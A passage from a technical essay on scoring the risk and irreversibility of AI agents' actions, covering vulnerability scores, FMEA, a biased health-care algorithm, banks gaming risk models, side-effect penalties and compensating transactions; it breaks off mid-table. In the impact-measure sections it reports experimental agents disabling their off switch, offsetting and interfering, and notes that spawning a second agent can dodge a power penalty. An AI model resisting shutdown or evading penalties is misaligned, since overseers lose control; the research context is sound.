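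Most users still want to keep CVSS. About 80 percent of those surveyed found it useful, often because it gives them a common way to tell customers how serious a flaw is. Even the participant who called it a "veneer of objectivity" considered it better than the alternatives.

#### A probability in place of a rating

Many severe software flaws are never exploited, so a severity score is a poor guide to which ones will be. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) proposed estimating the probability of exploitation directly. The first version of EPSS covered the year after a flaw's disclosure, while the current version covers the next 30 days and is updated daily. It is trained on records of past exploitation and uses information such as a flaw's age, its description and whether working attack code is public.

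Because EPSS predicts an event, researchers can check it. They use two measures. *Coverage* is the share of exploited flaws that a method flags, and *efficiency* is the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploit. Suppose attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws, and a method flags 200 flaws, including 40 of the 50. Its coverage is 80 percent and its efficiency is 20 percent. The F1 score combines the two as

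2 × coverage × efficiency / (coverage + efficiency),

which comes to 0.32 here and would be 1 for a perfect method.

According to *SecScore* (2024), EPSS's F1 score rose from 0.299 in the first version to 0.451 in the second and 0.728 in the third, while the number of variables grew from 16 to 1,477. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), which combines several scoring systems, reports that published research found EPSS significantly better than CVSS on coverage and efficiency.

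A probability also has a unit and a time limit, so it can be converted to cover a different period. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) converts the 30-day estimate to a yearly one by assuming that it stays constant, which the paper calls naive. On that basis, a 5 percent chance over 30 days becomes about 46 percent over a year. There is no comparable way to convert a CVSS score of 5 into a yearly figure.

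*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do or account for an organisation's own defences, and that FIRST doesn't share the underlying data or code. EPSS uses CVSS ratings as inputs, so the analysts' disagreements can still affect it. It is also trained only on detected attacks.

#### A decision tree in place of a score

Spring and colleagues built an alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the number with a decision tree. An organisation deciding when to install a patch answers questions about whether attackers are already using the flaw, how exposed its systems are, whether an attack can be automated, and how much an attack would harm its work or anyone's safety. Each combination of answers leads to one of four decisions: defer the patch, install it at the next scheduled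 update, install it ahead of schedule, or install it immediately.

Two analysts can still answer a question differently, but they can see which question they disagree about and whether it changes the decision. The tree also doesn't rank flaws that lead to the same decision, so a team with 300 patches to install immediately still has to choose where to start.

#### Where CVSS puts recovery

CVSS version 4.0 includes a metric called Recovery, which is close to the information an agent's gate needs. According to CERT/CC's *Recovery*, "Automatic" means the system restores its services by itself after an attack, "User" means the user has to intervene, and "Irrecoverable" means the user can't restore them.

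Recovery has no effect on a CVSS v4.0 score. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists it as a supplemental metric, and the specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, says that supplemental metrics "do not modify the final score". Two flaws can therefore score the same even if a company recovers from an attack on one in a minute and never recovers from an attack on the other. Recording recovery separately avoids mixing it with severity, but a team that sorts flaws by score alone will not see it.

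The definition also covers only services. If a thief copies the shop's customer list, the website keeps running, so there is no service to restore. "Irrecoverable" means that the user cannot restore the service, even if a provider such as Railway can.

### Bad arithmetic: the Risk Priority Number

Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to list the ways a product or manufacturing process could fail and decide which ones to deal with first. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often its cause occurs, and for detection, where 10 means that tests are very unlikely to catch the problem. For many years they multiplied the ratings to get a *Risk Priority Number*, or RPN:

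RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

The two failures below have invented descriptions. They show how equal products can hide very different dangers.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brake hose bursts, but tests catch nearly all faulty hoses | 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| A trim panel rattles, and tests almost never catch it | 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |

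If faulty hoses were a little rarer, with an occurrence rating of 4, the brake failure's RPN would fall to 80 and the rattle would rank first. Ties are also common. For example, 21 combinations of ratings give an RPN of 80, and their severity ratings range from 1 to 10.

In 2019 the American and German automotive industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that dropped the RPN, which Quality Digest (2020) describes as the product of three ordinal numbers. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) lists the replacement, *Action Priority*, among the most important changes. An engineer looks up the severity, occurrence and detection ratings in a table and reads off High, Medium or Low. The table gives most weight to severity and least to detection.

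A table like this uses only the order of the ratings, so nobody has to assume that a 6 is three times as bad as a 2. Its designers can also choose the result for each group of combinations separately, so good detection doesn't have to cancel out a severity of 10. But a failure that could kill someone still gets a Low if its cause is unlikely enough. The handbook also recommends that management review failures with a severity of 9 or 10 and a priority of High or Medium.

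The handbook also limits how far a safeguard can lower a rating. According to Quality Digest, a process that relies on workers following instructions can't get an occurrence rating below 2, however good the instructions are, and human inspection can't get a detection rating below 6. By the same principle, a gate's designer would give little credit to an approval prompt. A correction to the handbook by AIAG (2020) adds that the priority doesn't change if the team takes no action.

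The case for Action Priority is mainly logical: it removes an invalid multiplication. A committee still chose the table's contents by judgment, and a manufacturer would have to compare failures before and after adopting Action Priority to find out how much it helped.

### The wrong target: a health-care score

Hospitals in the United States use risk scores to find patients who need extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score. It came from a model fitted to large amounts of data, so its faults did not come from hand-set weights.

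The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's medical costs the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 percent for the extra care. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol them. The researchers had the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

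The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, where automatic identification began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

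The gap arose because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Likely reasons include barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, but a model that accurately predicts costs will still underestimate how ill Black patients are when less is spent on their care.

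To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They then trained three new models the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table compares the patients each model placed in its top 3 percent.

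| What the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models perform reasonably well on the usual tests of accuracy, but the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last.

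The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The maker and the researchers then retrained the model to predict a mixture of health and cost, leaving the rest of it unchanged, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. This result was calculated from existing records, so it doesn't show whether anyone's care improved. Diagnoses are also an imperfect proxy for health, because a doctor has to see a patient to make one.

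Predicting cost was a reasonable choice. The extra care was partly meant to save money, cost data are easy to get, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost to judge the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind. The obvious check was to compare the scores with actual costs, and it would have revealed almost no problems.

The doctors' review corrected very little. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 percent. A gate that escalates actions to a person may have the same weakness, since the score determines which actions the person sees and may influence how worried they are about them.

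### Gaming: banks that rate their own loans

Banks must fund part of their lending with *capital*, roughly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under rules called Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, the required amount depends on a risk weight for each loan. If a bank needs capital equal to 8 percent of its weighted loans, a €1 million loan requires €80,000 at a weight of 100 percent and €40,000 at 50 percent.

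A bank could use fixed weights or, with the regulator's approval, calculate weights from its own estimate of each borrower's *probability of default*, the chance that the borrower fails to meet its obligations within a year. A bank using its own estimates could therefore hold less capital by lowering them.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, had an unusually good way to test whether banks did this. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their sample adopted the new approach, but these made about half the loans. The adopters moved their loans over in stages, as the regulator approved each model. During the transition, they reported estimates for all their loans, but an estimate affected capital only if the loan had already moved.

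| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008 to 2012 | Estimate affects capital | Estimate does not yet affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, depending on the year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average risk weight | 49.0% | 61.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

The loans that appeared safer defaulted more often every year. The estimates that affected capital were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, while the others were about right or slightly too high.

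The two groups of loans could have differed in some other way. Banks moved the loans they knew best first, but that should have made those estimates more accurate. Behn and colleagues also compared two banks' estimates of the probability that the same borrower would default, made in the same year, when only one bank's estimate affected how much capital it had to hold. That bank reported a lower probability.

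The banks also underreported risk most when their estimates were already low, which is where lowering an estimate saves the most capital under the regulator's formula. They charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the risk, although higher rates alone could also have come from weaker competition for those customers. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), the published version of the study, concludes that banks systematically underreported risk and did so more when they gained more from it.

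The regulator accepted a model only after a bank had used it internally for at least three years, and it required the bank to check the model every year against actual defaults. But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which is hard for anyone to supervise.

Supporters of the approach point out that a fixed weight requires as much capital for a very safe loan as for a risky one, which discourages safe lending. The next version of the rules, Basel III, kept the banks' models and added further safeguards. Behn and colleagues favour simpler and more transparent rules. One such rule is a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, regardless of how risky the bank judges them to be. It would be harder to game, but it would also discourage safe lending.

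### What the repairs have in common

Each repair reduces the role of a single number. EPSS estimates how likely an attack is and leaves the damage to be judged separately. SSVC and Action Priority turn ratings into a decision without arithmetic. The maker of the health-care algorithm kept its data and method but stopped using cost alone to represent illness. A leverage ratio removes the bank's own estimate from the calculation.

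All of these methods still rely on someone's judgment to choose the branches of a tree, the cells of a table, the outcome a model predicts or the ratio a regulator requires. But these judgments are easier to find and argue about than a weight inside a formula. A shop owner who reads that her gate allows the deletion of a volume that has no backup can object to that rule, but she would find very little to object to in a weight of 0.20 for "capability".

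Some of these lessons apply to agents better than others. Many gates use software to assign ratings, so the results for tired or hurried analysts don't apply directly. A language model may be inconsistent in different ways, but this is easy to test by submitting the same tool call many times, with small changes of wording, and counting how often the score crosses the threshold. The test measures only consistency, so a lookup table would pass it perfectly and could still give wrong scores.

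EPSS is probably the hardest success to copy for agent actions. It pools observed attacks against many organisations, which works because the same flaw exists wherever the software is installed. The harm from deleting a volume depends on local details such as backups, so records pooled from thousands of organisations would help only if they included those details. A small Action Priority table needs no such records, and a designer could write one for an agent's tools in an afternoon.

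The health-care case applies to any gate whose score is fitted to past losses. Suppose the shop measures loss by the staff hours spent cleaning up after each mistake. A broken product page might take three hours to fix. A leaked customer list might take none, because nobody can get it back, so a score trained on those hours would rate the leak as harmless. A score fitted this way is especially likely to miss irreversible damage.

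The banking case applies when whoever produces the score benefits from a low one, as a tool's supplier might. An owner could borrow the study's design by sending a sample of tool calls to a second scorer whose scores don't affect any decisions. If the scores that control the gate are consistently lower for the same calls, something is biasing them downward. If the gate uses a single threshold, the owner should also look for unusually many scores just below it.

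Neither CVSS nor FMEA counts recovery in its score. The bank rules do, through an estimate called *loss given default*, the share of a loan that the bank fails to get back after a default. Expected loss is the probability of default times the amount owed times this share. These three can be multiplied because they are measured quantities, but banks still have to estimate them honestly. Some banks could estimate all three themselves, not just the probability of default, and Behn and colleagues found that the mismatch between risk weights and actual losses was more severe for loans under that version of the rules.

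## Irreversibility as a magnitude

Loss given default quantifies recovery, but only for loans. Researchers in automated planning and machine learning have looked for a similar measure for actions in general, including actions whose results have no price. They start with the yes-or-no question of whether an agent can return to its previous state.

### Getting back to the prior state

Planning software searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. It describes a *state* as the list of facts that are true at a given moment. Each action requires certain facts to be true beforehand, then makes some facts true and others false. An action is reversible if further actions can restore the exact state before it.

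*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) studies a stricter version of reversibility. An action is *uniformly reversible* if the same sequence of actions undoes it in every state where the agent might have taken it. Switching on the shop's holiday banner is uniformly reversible, because switching it off always restores the earlier state. Setting the price of a mug to $20 is reversible, but not uniformly, because the action that undoes it depends on whether the mug used to cost $25 or $30.

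Someone who sees only the new price can't tell which undo to use. The same problem can arise whenever an action overwrites a fact that its preconditions don't specify, because different earlier states look the same afterward. CoAgent addresses this in practice by requiring each tool to save whatever an undo will need.

Faber and colleagues include the set of possible earlier states in their definition of reversibility. Deleting a volume is reversible if every state in the set has a separate backup, but not if any state lacks one. A designer who assumed that every volume had a separate backup would have classified the deletion of PocketOS's volume as reversible.

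Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on which facts the description of the state includes. If it includes the activity log, switching the banner on and off never restores the original state, because the log has two more entries. If it leaves out what customers have read, publishing a confidential document and then taking it down counts as a perfect undo.

### When the result is uncertain

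Many actions can have more than one result. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) starts from two definitions by Med and colleagues (2024). An action is *weakly reversible* if every possible result leaves a path that might lead back to the state before the action. It is *strongly reversible* if the agent has a plan that always gets back to that state eventually, assuming that an action repeated forever produces each of its possible results.

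Canonaco and colleagues measure irreversibility by the total cost of the actions needed to get back to the earlier state. In their example, an agent shops for a user, and returning a delivered item has a cost of 10 while every other action has a cost of 1. Undoing the addition of an item to the cart has a cost of 1. To undo an order that hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel it, search again and put the item back in the cart, for a total of 3. If the item has shipped, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, and the total is 12.

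Even then, the item may sell out before it reaches the cart, and the agent has to search again. The order is strongly reversible because the agent eventually succeeds, but there is no upper limit on the effort required. Canonaco and colleagues suggest letting an agent act alone when the effort of recovery has a small guaranteed limit, and asking a person when it doesn't.

An unbounded worst case can sound more alarming than it should. If adding an item failed 10 percent of the time, recovering from a shipped order would cost about 12.2 on average. Canonaco and colleagues don't calculate averages, because their planning models don't include probabilities.

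The tests covered 1,871 actions from planning benchmarks. They showed that 900 were at least weakly reversible and 158 were irreversible, but were inconclusive for the other 813. Of the 900, 383 had a guaranteed limit on the cost of recovery. Another 506 had a recovery plan that always succeeds eventually but has no such limit, and 504 of those came from a single benchmark domain.

When every action counted as one step, the shortest recovery from an action's hardest-to-reverse result took 4.5 steps on average. When actions that involve more facts were given more weight, the lowest weighted total averaged 17.2, although each action kept the same classification. A measure of recovery effort therefore needs a stated unit, just as a financial loss does. For the shop, staff hours or dollars would be more useful than steps.

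### Counting what an action puts out of reach

Recovery cost cannot be calculated when a change cannot be undone, which is when an owner most wants to know how bad the change is. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) measure how many other states an action makes unreachable. They wanted a penalty that would discourage an agent from causing needless damage without requiring a designer to list every kind of damage.

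They first define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all the ways it could behave. The discount γ is above 0 and at most 1. With γ = 1, R is the best available chance of ever reaching y. With γ = 0.99, a state that takes ten steps to reach counts as 0.90, so a slow recovery also lowers the figure.

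The simplest measure of irreversibility is then

unreachability = 1 − R(s; s′),

where s is the state after the action and s′ is a baseline state, such as the one that doing nothing would have produced. With γ = 1, this measure equals 1 whenever the agent has no way back to s′, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred.

*Relative reachability* takes account of the size of the change. It is the average loss of reachability over all states:

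relative reachability = (1/|S|) × Σ max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x)).

The sum runs over every state x, and |S| is the number of states. Despite the name, a higher value means the agent has lost more.

Suppose a system has ten possible states, and all of them remain reachable if the agent does nothing. Action A makes only the current state unreachable. Action B makes the current state and seven others unreachable. With γ = 1, unreachability is 1 for both actions, while relative reachability is 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B.

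Suppose a designer describes one of the ten states in more detail by recording which of 11 photos appears on the shop's home page. That state becomes 11 states, and the total rises to 20.

| Description of the same system | Unreachability of A and B | Relative reachability of A | Relative reachability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten states | 1 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Split a state that stays reachable after both actions | 1 and 1 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
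| Split the present state | 1 and 1 | 0.55 | 0.9 |

The actions are the same in every row, but B looks eight times as bad as A in the first row and less than twice as bad in the last. If two actions make different states unreachable, a split could reverse their order.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, since people care far more about some states than others. With suitable weights, 11 photos needn't count 11 times. But somebody has to choose the weights, and the measure was meant to reduce that kind of judgment.

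A purely physical measure doesn't work either. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) retells a thought experiment in which an AI notices that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact is measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of side goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could still do on those goals. The agent maximises

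R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Here R is the reward for the agent's actual task and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total reward the agent could achieve on side goal i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. ∅ stands for doing nothing.

Suppose the shop's agent could achieve 10 on each of three side goals if it first did nothing. If it first deleted a volume, it could achieve 2 on the first goal, which needs the deleted files, 10 on the second, and 13 on the third, which benefits from free disk space. The sizes of these changes add up to 8 + 0 + 3 = 11. Dividing by 30, the total for doing nothing first, gives a penalty of about 0.37 before applying λ.

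Measuring side goals can detect losses that measuring reachability misses. Suppose the agent moves the shop's archive to a service that returns any file within a minute but charges $500 each time. If the states describe only files, every state is about as reachable as before, but the agent would be much less able to achieve a side goal of retrieving old files cheaply.

Turner and colleagues count the gain of 3 as part of the penalty because an agent can also cause trouble by becoming more capable. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, avoiding shutdown increases what it can achieve on almost every side goal, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. In a later test by Krakovna and colleagues, which used never having acted as the baseline, agents disabled their off switch when only losses were penalized but left it alone when gains were penalized too. The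 drawback is that counting gains also penalizes the agent for making useful improvements.

The side goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent had to reach a goal square without pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck forever. Five randomly generated side goals were enough to make the agent avoid doing so. The tests used tiny grids, and it is much less clear what a random goal would look like for an agent that sends email.

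### What to compare the result with

Both measures need a baseline, as harm does. A poorly chosen baseline may cause an agent that plans around the penalty to behave strangely.

Using a *starting-state baseline* means comparing with how things stood when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its own goal without touching the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Preventing changes that have nothing to do with the agent is called *interference*. Similarly, a shop agent whose baseline was the state of the shop on Monday morning would have a reason to block Tuesday's orders.

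An *inaction baseline* avoids this by comparing the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had never acted. In another test, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

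The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with skipping only that action. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed damage, the software simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing more. Otherwise, the penalty would not count the breaking of a vase that the agent put on the belt, because by the time the vase broke, the baseline would include the broken vase too.

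This is the natural baseline for a gate, since the alternative to allowing a call is usually to refuse it. But it can leave damage unpenalised. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing at any point would cause a crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if the shop's agent has taken the old order system offline and is about to start the new one, refusing the next call leaves the shop with no working order system.

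The stepwise baseline also doesn't reduce an agent's penalty when the agent prevents the harm it set in motion. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty. A version that counts gains would also penalize it for closing the door. The paper concludes that offsetting is still an unsolved problem, because people want an agent to reverse the temporary steps it took along the way but not the result it was asked to produce.

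In Krakovna and colleagues' main experiments, relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline avoided all the problems tested for. Simple unreachability failed when an agent had to move a box, because it gave the same penalty for pushing the box into a corner as for pushing it aside. These are best-case results, because the researchers chose the penalty weight for each test that gave the best performance by a standard hidden from the agent, which a shop owner wouldn't have.

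### Learning reversibility from data

The number can also be learned from records. In *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019), Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues train a function h that tends to rise as time passes. States with broken vases usually come after states with intact ones, so they get higher values. The rise in h from one state to the next estimates how hard the change is to reverse. In their experiments, breaking a hundred vases raised h by about a hundred times as much as breaking one.

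The estimate depends on who was acting when the data were collected. Rahaman and colleagues describe a craftsman who repairs broken pottery. In records of his work, broken pots come before whole ones, so breaking a pot could look like a step backwards in time. They collect data from random actions, which is safe in a simulation but not on the shop's production server. If the shop used its own logs, and its hosting company had always restored deleted volumes on request, deletion would look reversible until the company stopped doing so.

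Two states can also get the same value of h because no recorded path connects them, so a difference of zero doesn't prove that an action is reversible. A gate should treat an action with no history as unknown, even when the learned estimate is zero.

### From grid worlds to current agents

These experiments with penalties and learned estimates all date from before 2025, and most used simple simulated worlds. Krakovna and colleagues' exact measure requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which they considered impractical for anything more complex than a grid. It is even less practical for software agents, because nobody can list all the states of a company's files, accounts and customers.

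Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt Turner and colleagues' penalty to language-model agents by comparing reviewers' scores for an action with their scores for a cautious alternative. The resulting penalty measures irreversibility only if the reviewers' scores do. Canonaco and colleagues' recovery costs come closer to measuring irreversibility, and a designer could estimate them for a handful of tools without listing every state. However, Canonaco and colleagues' evidence comes from planning benchmarks, not from agents working on live systems.

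### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists derived a measure of irreversibility differently. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible projects such as building on wild land. If people may learn more about a project by waiting, going ahead now gives up the chance to use that information, a loss that is easy to overlook. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping this chance *quasi-option value*.

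Suppose deleting an old storage volume would leave the shop $100 better off if nobody needs the data and $80 worse off if somebody does, with equal odds. Deleting it now has an expected value of

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = $10.

If the owner can wait a week and find out for certain, she will delete the volume only when nobody needs it. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = $50,

before any cost of delay. The chance to learn first is worth $40, so she should wait if the delay costs less than that. An owner who looked only at the expected value of $10 would have deleted the volume.

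The same calculation puts a price on irreversibility. Suppose the shop could undo a mistaken deletion before it did any damage, at some cost.

| If the deletion was a mistake | Value of deleting now | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop can't undo it and loses $80 | $10 | $50 | $40 |
| The shop can undo it for $40 | $30 | $50 | $20 |
| The shop can undo it for $10 | $45 | $50 | $5 |
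| The shop can undo it for free | $50 | $50 | $0 |

Waiting is valuable only if it brings useful information. If a week of asking around gave the right answer three times out of four, waiting would be worth $27.50 instead of $50, and the gain would fall to $17.50. If the owner learned nothing, there would be no gain.

An irreversible action can also have no quasi-option value. If the deletion were worth either $100 or $20, the owner would go ahead whatever she learned. The same may be true of publishing a correct report. Waiting can also remove an option, for example when a supplier's offer expires that night.

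Unlike relative reachability, this measure counts only the possibilities that matter to the owner, and it doesn't change when somebody describes the states in more detail. But it requires probabilities and dollar values, which designers of hand-set scores often don't have. They may not need exact figures to use the idea. For example, Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives customers time to notice a mistake and barely inconveniences most of them, and Railway doesn't have to calculate what each volume is worth.

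### Using the number

A magnitude is useful mainly because it allows trade-offs. Krakovna and colleagues compare an agent that breaks a vase to save a few steps with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Neither action can be undone, so a rule against irreversible actions would forbid both. A penalty can be large enough to stop an agent from breaking the vase but small enough to let it break the eggs.

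The right penalty weight, λ, can be difficult to find. In Turner and colleagues' tests, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which put every side goal out of reach. The penalty for finishing was therefore exactly λ, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1. Designers often start with a high weight and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good weights may be so narrow that a reduction can take the agent straight from doing nothing to acting unsafely.

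A larger change isn't always worse. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Its controller might choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the weight of the penalty wouldn't fix this, because the measure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of waste. A gate that uses a measure of irreversibility still needs a separate estimate of harm.

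The number also leaves out who can restore what was lost. Naiff and Goel point out that reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself can still do. If the shop's agent gives up its own access to the order database, both measures may record a large loss, even though the owner has lost nothing. If the agent deletes a volume that only the hosting company can restore, the figure depends on whether the model includes asking the company for help. An agent can also avoid a penalty on gaining power by creating a second agent, because the second agent's abilities don't count as its own.

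A single number also leaves out time limits and costs. Suppose three deletions each have a relative reachability of 0.4. The hosting company can reverse the first if somebody asks within 48 hours, a data-recovery firm can reverse the second for $5,000, and nobody can reverse the third. The owner would want to be alerted promptly to the first, to decide whether to pay for recovery of the second, and to be able to veto the third, but she can't tell them apart by their scores.

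Actions that are reversible individually can also be irreversible in combination. If the shop has a volume and one backup, deleting the volume is reversible, because the agent can restore it from the backup. Deleting the backup is also reversible, because the agent can make another copy. If the software assigns each deletion a score of zero in advance, the two together also score zero, although they destroy the data permanently. A score calculated from the current state would be above zero for the second deletion, but only if the gate's record of that state includes the first.

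## Irreversibility as a type

Scoring each deletion as zero omits the fact that restoring the volume depends on the backup. An alternative is to describe recovery with a *type*, a kind of value with rules about what software may do with it. Programmers use types to prevent mistakes such as adding a customer's name to a price.

Units do a similar job in physics. Adding 3 metres to 4 seconds makes no sense without a stated conversion, such as the speed of a cart. If the cart moves at 2 metres per second, the 4 seconds convert to 8 metres and the total is 11 metres. A *typed quantity* is a value labelled with its kind and conditions, so that nobody can add it to a value of another kind without stating a conversion.

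By the same reasoning, software shouldn't add "irreversible" to a $15 bank fee. Quasi-option value is one possible way to convert irreversibility into dollars. In the earlier example, it priced the inability to undo a mistaken deletion at $40, using a probability and a loss that anyone can dispute. Xia and colleagues' score adds points for the type of operation to points for urgency without any such figures.

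The analogy with units is limited because reversibility classes can't be added the way seconds can, so combining them requires a separate rule.

### Labels, ordered classes and records

The simplest type is a bare label, such as "refund" or "external email". Software can use a label to look up a rule, but not to decide which of two actions is worse.

Reversibility classes are ordered from read-only through reversible and compensable to irreversible, so software can determine which of two actions is harder to undo. The order only concerns recovery, so it doesn't show which action would do more harm.

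A record adds detail, with separate fields for who can restore the earlier state, how, until when, at what cost, and what would still be different afterwards. The three deletions all had a relative reachability of 0.4, but their records differ considerably. Some of the details below are invented.

| Field | First deletion | Second deletion | Third deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can restore the data | The hosting company | A data-recovery firm | Nobody |
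| Means | Cancelling the deletion | Reading the old disk | None |
| Until when | 48 hours after the deletion | Until someone reuses the disk | Not applicable |
| Cost | One support request | $5,000 | Not applicable |
| Left over | A short outage | A longer outage and a few damaged files | Permanent loss |

A reversibility class summarises a record from one party's point of view. The owner could call the first deletion reversible, the second compensable (if she accepts a few damaged files) and the third irreversible. For an agent that can't contact the hosting company or spend money, all three are irreversible.

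### Sagas and compensation

Database designers needed classes like these long before agents existed. A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted the actions in a transaction by what the system must do if the transaction fails. Writing to a temporary file is "unprotected" and does not need to be undone. An ordinary change to the database is "protected", meaning the system must be able to undo it. Dispensing cash is "real", because nobody can undo it.

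Each kind of action has its own procedure instead of its own number of points. The system doesn't log unprotected actions, logs what it needs to undo protected ones, and delays real actions until the transaction commits (becomes final). An agent's emails could likewise wait until the agent has finished every step that might fail.

Holding actions back doesn't work when a job involves other organisations. In Gray's example, a travel agent books a flight, a car and a hotel for a customer, who then cancels the trip. The airline's booking is already final, so the travel agent can't undo it and has to run a *compensating transaction*, such as a cancellation. Gray proposed that each completed step should return the name and details of its compensating transaction, and that the system should log them. This log entry is an early form of the record described above, but it lacks a deadline and a list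 of what will be left over. Gray suggested that, as a last resort, the compensating transaction could send a person a message asking for help.

Garcia-Molina and Salem named this pattern in *Sagas* (1987). Long transactions hold database resources and delay shorter ones. A *saga* is a long transaction split into a sequence of smaller ones so that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga succeeds or compensating transactions amend the part that has already run.

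Compensation doesn't necessarily restore the earlier state. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. By then, the purchase may have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Depending on its policy, the shop may give a refund or store credit, and it may or may not cancel the order to the supplier. One of the paper's main tests of a compensation compares the result with a hypothetical history in which everything else happened but the purchase didn't. That history is much like the baseline in the counterfactual account of harm, and any differences from it belong in the "left over" field.

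Restoring a saved copy can do damage by erasing later changes. Suppose the agent wrongly lowers the stock count for a mug from 50 to 40, and customers then buy three. Restoring the old value sets the count to 50, but the shop has 47 mugs. Adding 10 to the current count of 37 gives the correct total. Gray noted that this works for sums because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order, and that nobody knew how far the method would generalise. The "means" field should therefore specify whether an undo restores an old value or reverses only the agent's change.

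### Classes for agents' actions

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, adapt these ideas to agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. They define four classes:

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action doesn't change the outside world | Reading a file |
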